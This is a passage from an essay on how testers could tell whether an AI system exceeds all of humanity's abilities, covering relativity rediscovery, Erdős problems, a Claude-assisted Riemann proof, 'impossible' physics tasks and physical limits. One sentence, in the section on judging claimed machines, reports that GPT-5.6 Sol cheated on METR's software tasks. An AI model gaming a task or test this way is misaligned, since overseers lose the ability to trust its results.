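Zahavy concedes that a model given the assumptions Einstein had by 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. He allows that it might also find the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann discarded nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that these didn't reduce to Newton's law. A model might notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in the theory of electromagnetism, but he thinks it couldn't invent the principle that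 resolves such a conflict.

One weakness of this argument is that all of Einstein's colleagues also knew how falling feels, but they didn't come up with the equivalence principle, so bodily experience is not sufficient. It may not be necessary either, because the thought experiment takes only a few sentences to describe. A conflict between two theories can also start a search for a better one, even when the data give no reason to look. Zahavy answers that a system looking for simplicity would probably have patched Newton's theory with something like Vulcan, since curved spacetime made things more complicated before it made them simpler.

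Zahavy's evidence is a single historical case, and he ran no experiments. He says that the ARC puzzles test part of abduction, because they offer too few examples for induction and give no instructions. Models have become much better at such puzzles since he wrote, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. GPT-5.5 also had to form hypotheses to find the rules of ARIA's chemistry world. These rules are much simpler than general relativity, so he could still be right about the largest steps, but his phrase "structurally incapable" looks too strong.

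In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) make a similar point but don't claim that the limit is permanent. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI contributions to the first two, such as weather prediction and a formula for the concentration of dark matter. For new frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity, they give only a question mark. They think AI mainly lacks the ability to pose the right question or choose the right principle.

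Physicists quoted by Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* seem to agree. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and some of its answers exposed errors in the experts' solutions. But Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists, said current models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth studying. The Einstein test can't measure that taste, because the committee supplies the question. In a harder version, the committee could give a system the physics of 1906 and ask what it would work on.

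### What rediscovery would show

A system that passed by rediscovering general relativity would have matched Einstein, who had some help from Grossmann. It might not have outdone his contemporaries, because the mathematician David Hilbert was working toward the same equations in November 1915. Newton and Leibniz likewise each invented calculus. A system can only tie with humanity on a discovery that people have already made, as on a test with an answer key.

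A system that rediscovered general relativity could still surpass Einstein in speed. He worked on the theory for about eight years, so a system that found it in a week would easily meet Genewein and colleagues' requirement to be ten times faster. A system that passed such tests for ten different discoveries would match the best person in each case. This is one way to combine people's abilities, but it would cover only physics and mathematics. To surpass humanity in results, a system would have to use the knowledge of 1911 to discover something that physicists still don't know.

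### Problems that nobody has solved

A test that uses an open problem needs no cut-off date, since there is no known solution to leak. Mathematical answers can also be quick to check. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can confirm that each step follows from the previous ones. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, which are popular test material.

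Early claims that AI had solved open Erdős problems were overstated. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found neglected solutions on the internet, as Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports. Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved problem 124, open for over 30 years, in six hours. The proof was valid, but it solved an easier version of the problem. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that without this condition it follows from a known result.

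We therefore can't use a proof checker to determine whether the statement is the one mathematicians care about. We also can't judge how hard a problem is by the 30 years it went unsolved, because people may have spent very little of that time on it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the Erdős problems, compared Aristotle's version to competition problems in difficulty.

Results have improved since then. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine open Erdős problems, two of them 56 years old, and used Lean to check the proofs. On Adamczewski and Bloom's list of 68 open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) within a fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts.

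A low success rate on a fixed list of problems can be more informative than a large number of successes when the number of attempts is unknown. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from one unreleased model. Many included Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. The 722 results could have come from 800 attempts or from 80,000, which would suggest very different abilities.

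Mathematicians can't check results as fast as AI now produces them. In late November they still had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to work through, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. A computer can quickly check the Lean proofs in OpenAI's collection, but people still have to confirm that each statement is the intended one, and the other manuscripts need expert readers.

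### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years despite the attention it received. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these are the negative even numbers, and according to the hypothesis all the others lie on a single line. If so, the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as mathematicians had hoped.

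On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They ran several independent proof checkers and, to avoid the mistake with problem 124, confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

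Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof yet, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require that at least two years pass and that mathematicians generally accept the proof.

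This is much better evidence of exceptional ability than any of the Erdős results. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution probably requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody can tell whether the proof contains a new framework until people have understood it. If it does, it would weaken Zahavy's argument and might fill a gap in mathematics like the one Shalyt and colleagues found in physics.

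The proof isn't yet evidence that Claude exceeds all humans combined, even in mathematics. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach, so the proof shows what the two could do together. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end, but nobody has reported whether Claude could have found the approach alone.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, a person solved the problem at about the same time, so the problem can't be used to distinguish Claude's abilities from humanity's. If it is wrong, Claude helped to do something that no group of people had managed.

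*Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI managers at the Andon Labs shops forgot orders and their own rules, which makes this seem plausible.

### Which problems would come closer

The more work people have put into a problem without solving it, the stronger the evidence that it is difficult. If each person-year of serious work has the same small, independent chance of solving the problem, then after N person-years without success, that chance is at most about 3/N, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 person-years, it could still be as high as about 0.3%.

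Genewein and colleagues' experts would supply about 300,000 person-years of work. With a 0.3% chance of success per person-year, they would be practically certain to solve the problem, so 1,000 person-years of failure doesn't show that it is beyond them. People would need to have worked on the problem for about 1.3 million person-years without solving it before we could conclude, with the same confidence, that the experts would have less than an even chance. If the world has 100,000 research mathematicians, all of them would have to work on it for 13 years. Probably no problem in mathematics has ever received that much work.

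This calculation is unfavourable to the system, because 3/N is only an upper limit and the real chance may be far lower. Adding more experts also wouldn't help if a problem needs an idea that none of them would have. Still, solving a single open problem, even a famous one, can't show that a system is better than the best group people could organise.

A long list of problems would be better evidence if independent experts fixed it in advance and published every failure. They should prefer problems with a documented history of serious attempts, such as failed proofs, partial results and large prizes. Human teams could work on the same list over the same period, with funding and without the system's help. This would measure what organised people could do instead of guessing, although even a large human team would be far smaller than humanity. The system would have to work without a mathematician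 like Alpöge to steer it.

The list would also need problems from outside mathematics, such as finding a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease, a search on which companies have spent billions. Solutions to these problems take much longer to check. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists working on quantum gravity have tried for decades to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory. IO+ reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and that another physicist, Peter Woit, called the work a publicity stunt.

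Even a flawless paper wouldn't have settled the matter, because a theory of physics can be mathematically perfect and still be false of our universe, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out. General relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit, but astronomers already knew about that anomaly. The theory's prediction that the Sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian amount was a stronger test, and physicists had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to check it. Nobody yet has the observations that would decide between the proposed theories of quantum gravity, so a system might have the right answer for decades before anyone could confirm it.

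## Tests that ask for what current physics rules out

A working device is usually easier to judge than a theory of quantum gravity, so testers could ask a system to do something physicists now consider impossible, such as sending a message faster than light. If it succeeded, it would have done something that none of Tegmark's "all 8 billion of us" knew how to do.

Nobody appears to have published a formal test that requires something current physics rules out, though some people have come close. Thompson's (2024) *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* lists 50 signs of superintelligence, the 49th of which is "Faster-than-light travel developed". His own threshold is much lower, since he only requires a machine to match a human expert in practically any field.

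Noever and McKee (2024), in *The Impossible Test*, collected 675 problems that nobody had solved, from proving Legendre's conjecture about prime numbers to constructing a muon collider. They had in mind a future machine that might propose "previously impossible" answers. But their multiple-choice test gives a point only for choosing "I don't know", which the best models of 2024 did on 62% to 68% of the questions. The test therefore measures whether models admit ignorance, and a system that had proved Legendre's conjecture would find no correct answer among the options.

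Tests that ask for something current physics rules out are attractive because the system couldn't have copied the answer. People wrote the answer keys to all other tests, and a model that rediscovers relativity may have read a brief mention of it, but nobody has written down how to build a faster-than-light radio.

People may also be poor judges of what is impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes a hypothetical chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it can't conceive of ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A superintelligence's plans might be as far beyond us. The post also gives the sceptics' reply that people can easily imagine starships even though they can't build them, so perhaps nothing is as far outside our imagination as a helicopter is outside a chimpanzee's.

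As evidence, the blog describes o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, guessing where photographs were taken. It correctly placed a picture of some rocks and a home-made flag near Gorak Shep in Nepal, though it failed on a close-up of a lawn. o3's guessing looked like magic to most people, but an expert player lost to it only narrowly, and a few people beat its score on the same pictures. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* describes Trevor Rainbolt recognising Indonesia from a photograph of blue sky. Some people may therefore already be able to do what amazes bystanders, so experts need to judge what is impossible.

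### Four meanings of "impossible"

Experts call things impossible for different reasons, and a test means something different in each case.

| Why people call it impossible | Example | What success would require |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicts logic or mathematics | A program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop | Nothing could achieve it |
| A well-tested law forbids it | A machine that runs forever and does useful work without fuel | The law would have to be wrong |
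| Nobody knows how to do it | A superconductor that works at room temperature and normal pressure | A new method or material |
| Experts merely believe it can't happen | Useful power from atomic nuclei, as of 1933 | The experts would have to be mistaken |

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever on that input. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. D runs forever if H's answer is that the program stops, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own code, H's answer is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

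More intelligence wouldn't produce a general method for deciding whether any given program eventually stops, although many individual cases are solvable. In 2024, an online group finished working out which Turing machines with five states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape.

Laws of physics rest on evidence rather than proof. A perpetual motion machine would break the conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for such machines in 1775, and nobody has built one since.

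In *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), the physicist Michio Kaku sorted impossible things into three classes. Skeptic magazine lists what he put in each. Class I technologies, such as invisibility and force fields, break no known law, and he expected them within a century or two. Class II technologies, such as time travel, are at the edge of known physics and might take thousands or millions of years. Class III contains only perpetual motion and precognition (seeing the future), which violate known laws. He wrote that if these proved possible, "they would represent a fundamental shift in our understanding of physics" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2008).

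Kaku put faster-than-light travel in Class II, so Thompson's 49th sign may not be strictly impossible. Relativity limits how fast anything can move through space, but not how fast space can stretch. In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre used this to describe a "warp drive" that satisfies Einstein's equations. The drive would need large amounts of negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce. A tester who wanted a clear violation of known physics would have to ask for a signal that overtakes light in ordinary space.

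In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch uses a simpler division, arguing that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. His reason is that if no amount of knowledge could bring about some change in matter, that would be a regularity in nature, and so a law forbidding the change. On this view, either an undiscovered law rules out room-temperature superconductors or people can make them once somebody finds the method.

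This is a good reason not to dismiss a goal just because nobody knows how to reach it. But a tester can't use it to work out which goals are achievable, because we don't know all the laws of physics. Even the right knowledge may not be enough in practice. Genewein and colleagues note that some logically possible arrangements of matter would need more space or energy than is available.

In a recent case from computer science, experts may have been wrong about what is impossible. Suppose a puzzle has n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but under the exponential time hypothesis, the number of steps in the worst case still grows exponentially with n, and no method can reduce the growth rate below some fixed minimum.

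Most experts had believed this conjecture for about 30 years, and hundreds of papers used it to argue that other problems are hard. According to Thompson, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an internal model had proved it false, with a proof in Lean. Genewein and colleagues refer more cautiously to "candidate refutations". If the proof holds up, an AI system has shown that something most computer scientists thought impossible can be done. But a conjecture is much weaker than a mathematical proof or a well-tested law.

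### Impossibilities that people overturned

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in his *Cours de philosophie positive* that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were showing that each element emits and absorbs light at its own wavelengths, and Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun. The crucial data came from Joseph von Fraunhofer, who had mapped the dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte made his claim.

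Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine", as The Times reported the next day. Physicists knew that nuclei contained a lot of energy, but their experiments used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard read the report and, by his own account, soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942. Rutherford's claim was correct for the methods known in 1933, but he assumed that nobody would find a better one.

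In April 1982 Dan Shechtman saw an alloy of aluminium and manganese produce a diffraction pattern with tenfold symmetry, meaning that it looked the same after a turn of 36°. Textbooks had a proof that no crystal could do this, based on the assumption that a crystal's atoms repeat at regular intervals. A rotation by an angle θ can preserve a repeating pattern only if 2 cos θ is a whole number. Besides a full turn, this allows turns of 60°, 90°, 120° and 180°. It rules out a turn of 36° because 2 cos 36° is about 1.618.

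The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to Shechtman's alloy, whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never exactly repeats. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, denied that such "quasicrystals" existed until he died in 1994. Shechtman received a Nobel Prize for discovering them in 2011.

People achieved all of this, so overturning a similar belief wouldn't make a system more capable than humanity. Luck can also play a part. Shechtman wasn't looking for quasicrystals, and an automated laboratory that tried thousands of alloys might find something equally surprising without understanding it.

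These cases also give little evidence about how often well-tested laws fail, because none of them broke such a law. People remember the experts who wrongly called something impossible and forget the many who were right, such as those who doubted perpetual motion machines.

*What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* cites Newton's theory of gravity as a precedent. A great deal of evidence supported the theory, but it failed under some conditions and Einstein replaced it. If an AI found a similar mistake in current physics, it might be able to do things we now believe impossible.

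But better physics can also make more things impossible. Newton's laws set no maximum speed, and relativity introduced one. A new theory also has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it, so it mostly changes predictions for conditions that nobody has tested. Until 1956, for example, physicists assumed that the laws of nature don't distinguish left from right. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had checked this for the weak nuclear force, and within months Chien-Shiung Wu's team found that it was false. A system trying to overturn physics should probably look for such gaps, and a tester who names a law that physicists have checked thousands of times is directing it to where it is least likely to succeed.

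### What a pass or a failure would show

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is superintelligent in the strict sense, and asks it to break a law of physics. The law is wrong with probability 0.001, and if it is wrong, a superintelligence would find a way to break it half the time. A superintelligence therefore has a 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 chance of passing. A lesser system is one-tenth as likely to pass.

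| | If the system is superintelligent | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Chance of failing | 0.9995 | 0.99995 |

Because the tester began at 50%, Bayes's rule only requires dividing the first number in a row by the sum of both:

- After a failure: 0.9995 / (0.9995 + 0.99995) = 49.99%
- After a pass: 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00005) = 91%

A pass would be strong evidence, but the tester has only about a 1 in 3,600 chance of seeing one. A failure is far more likely and would barely change the tester's opinion.

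A test that asks for what current physics rules out is like a test that asks a chess program to checkmate on White's first move, which the rules don't allow. AlphaZero would fail that test just as a beginner would, even though *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* describes it as strong enough to beat all humans combined.

If warp drives are impossible, their absence is not evidence of how intelligent any system is. Some people still treat it as informative. Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, thinks superintelligence has already arrived and has turned out to be "incremental", partly because people were told to expect something that "designs warp drives". His threshold for superintelligence is low, since he compares a model with a person's ten smartest friends.

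The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a position that fits the calculation better. He writes that he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but that he would say it had arrived if an AI did certain things. Breaking a law of physics could be one of those things without being a requirement.

The 91% figure also holds only if the judges never make mistakes. If they wrongly accept 1% of failed attempts, most apparent passes are false, and a pass raises the tester's belief only from 50% to 51%. For a pass to raise it to 90%, the judges would have to accept fewer than about six in every million failed attempts.

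### Mistaken claims in physics

Physicists' surprising results are wrong far more often than that. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, had travelled the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds. Random error alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million attempts.

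But that calculation covered only the errors the team knew about. In February 2012 OPERA reported that a fibre-optic cable had not been plugged in properly, which had distorted the timing. Other experiments in the same laboratory then found no sign that neutrinos travelled faster than light.

Physicists had good reason to be sceptical from the start. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth within hours of its light. They would have arrived about four years early if they had exceeded the speed of light by about one part in 40,000, as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to. This check wasn't decisive, because the star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

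Claims that break no physical law can fail in the same way. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, meaning that it had no electrical resistance. A video showed a piece partly floating above a magnet. Other laboratories traced a sudden drop in resistance near 104 °C to an impurity, copper sulphide, whose structure changes at about that temperature. Ordinary magnetism could explain the floating. In August researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart made pure crystals of the material and found they were insulators.

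The claim that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor was refuted within about a month because the recipe was public and the ingredients were cheap. OPERA needed five months to find the error behind its report of faster-than-light neutrinos, and few laboratories could repeat the experiment. A test should therefore require the system to publish instructions that independent teams can follow without its help.

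Watching a machine run isn't enough to show that it breaks the laws of physics, because it may have a hidden energy source. For example, a sealed 10-kilogram box could be presented as a machine that produces 10 watts forever. If it were full of petrol, at about 46 million joules per kilogram, and could draw in air, it could in principle run for 17 months. A radioactive source could keep it going for decades. The judges would have to open the box, and they would need to be especially careful with an AI system that might cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's software tasks.

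### Limits on any system

Some limits would apply even to a system far more capable than humanity. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the four in this table. The values follow from standard physical constants.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | How fast information travels | At least 67 milliseconds to the far side of the Earth, along the surface |
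| Landauer's principle | Energy needed to erase one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K |
| Bremermann's limit | How fast matter can process information | About 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram |
| Bekenstein bound | How much information fits in a given space with a given energy | About 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for 1 kg within a 10 cm radius |

Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature (300 K), it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A processor that uses 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation, about 240 million times the bound for one bit. Each operation handles dozens of bits, so chips could still become millions of times more efficient before reaching the bound. The bound also applies only to erasing information,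 so a computer that erased less could use less energy.

The speed of light matters sooner. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, and a system that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would experience that delay as about 11 minutes. A cluster spread around the world could still divide up its work, but its parts would communicate too slowly, relative to their thinking, for quick back-and-forth.

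Prediction has limits as well. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until they affect large-scale motion, and that quantum physics makes some of these uncertainties unavoidable. If the errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add about 20 more. Some experiments, such as a ten-year drug trial, also have to run in real time.

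Some limits from computing are less certain than they look. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but many claims that a problem is too hard for any computer depend on unproven assumptions such as the exponential time hypothesis. These claims also often concern the worst case, whereas an approximate answer to a typical case may be easy to find and good enough. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route through 500 addresses if it can quickly find one that is 1% longer.

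Genewein and colleagues point out that none of this shows whether a superintelligence could achieve goals such as "curing" ageing or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The physical limits are so far above current technology that they rule out almost nothing people want.

Recognising a limit is also part of being capable. In the 1930s, British scientists investigated a radio "death ray" for attacking enemy aircraft. They soon found it was impossible but discovered a way to detect planes that became radar, according to Physics World's *Mission impossible*. A system that responded to an impossible request this way would have done excellent work, but a test that counted only the death ray would record a failure.

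### Goals that physics allows but experts expect to take decades

A better test would set goals that physics appears to allow but that experts expect to take decades. Suppose a superintelligence has a 50% chance of reaching such a goal within the allowed time and a lesser system has a 5% chance. If the tester again starts out 50% confident that the system is a superintelligence, a pass still raises that confidence to 91%, while a failure now lowers it to 34%. The chance of a pass is 27.5%, a thousand times higher than in the test involving the law of physics.

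OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed something like this to the physicist David Deutsch on 24 September 2025 (date from SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). He asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). However, they were discussing AGI, not superintelligence, and nobody can yet check a theory of quantum gravity by experiment.

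A room-temperature superconductor would be a better goal than Noever and McKee's muon collider. A laboratory could test a superconductor sample within days, but the collider would take years and a great deal of money to build, however good the design was.

The goals also need precise wording. Thompson has used the same list since November 2024, so he can't have chosen the goals to fit later results. But "First new discovery" is so broad that he has repeatedly marked it as partially achieved in his log, for anything from possible new planets to proteins that neutralise scorpion venom. Other signs on the list, such as the end of national borders, depend on what people want as much as on what a system can do.

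Even when a goal is precise, testers need to check carefully that nobody has already reached it. In November 2026 Thompson recorded that 48 AI agents had found a Maya site in Mexico that the national archaeology institute didn't know about. He withdrew the entry after it emerged that researchers had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper, which the agents had missed.

Expert forecasts are the weakest part of this test. Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later, without AI. A single early success may therefore show only that the experts were too pessimistic, so testers should set many goals. If experts give each of 20 goals a 5% chance of being reached within five years, about one should be reached. If the goals were independent, the chance of reaching five or more would be about 1 in 400.

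Goals in the same field aren't independent. One advance in simulating materials might achieve several at once, and the experts could all be too pessimistic about them. Testers could reduce this problem by drawing up 40 goals, giving the system a random half, and having well-funded human teams work on the rest without it. If the system reached eight of its goals and the teams reached one of theirs, pessimistic forecasts couldn't explain the difference.

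Such a result would still fall short of showing that a system exceeds all humans combined. If 5,000 researchers expected to need 30 years to reach a goal, that would be 150,000 person-years of work, less than Genewein and colleagues' imaginary group of experts would supply. A better-organised group might also finish much sooner than a real field.

The system would need laboratories too. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" now hold models back from greatly surpassing humanity in every field, and that intelligence no longer does. Wang's company sells AI, so he has an interest in saying this. Knowing how to carry out an experiment is also itself an ability. But a system without a furnace can't make a superconductor, so the testers would have to give it and the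 human teams the same equipment and staff.

Successes on such a test might look ordinary. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* predicts that any energy source a superintelligence built, even a fusion plant, would probably be one people had already considered. A fusion plant that sold cheap electricity would surprise physicists much less than a perpetual motion machine. But building the plant in two years when experts had expected it to take 40 would be good evidence of ability, and anyone with an electricity meter could check that it worked.
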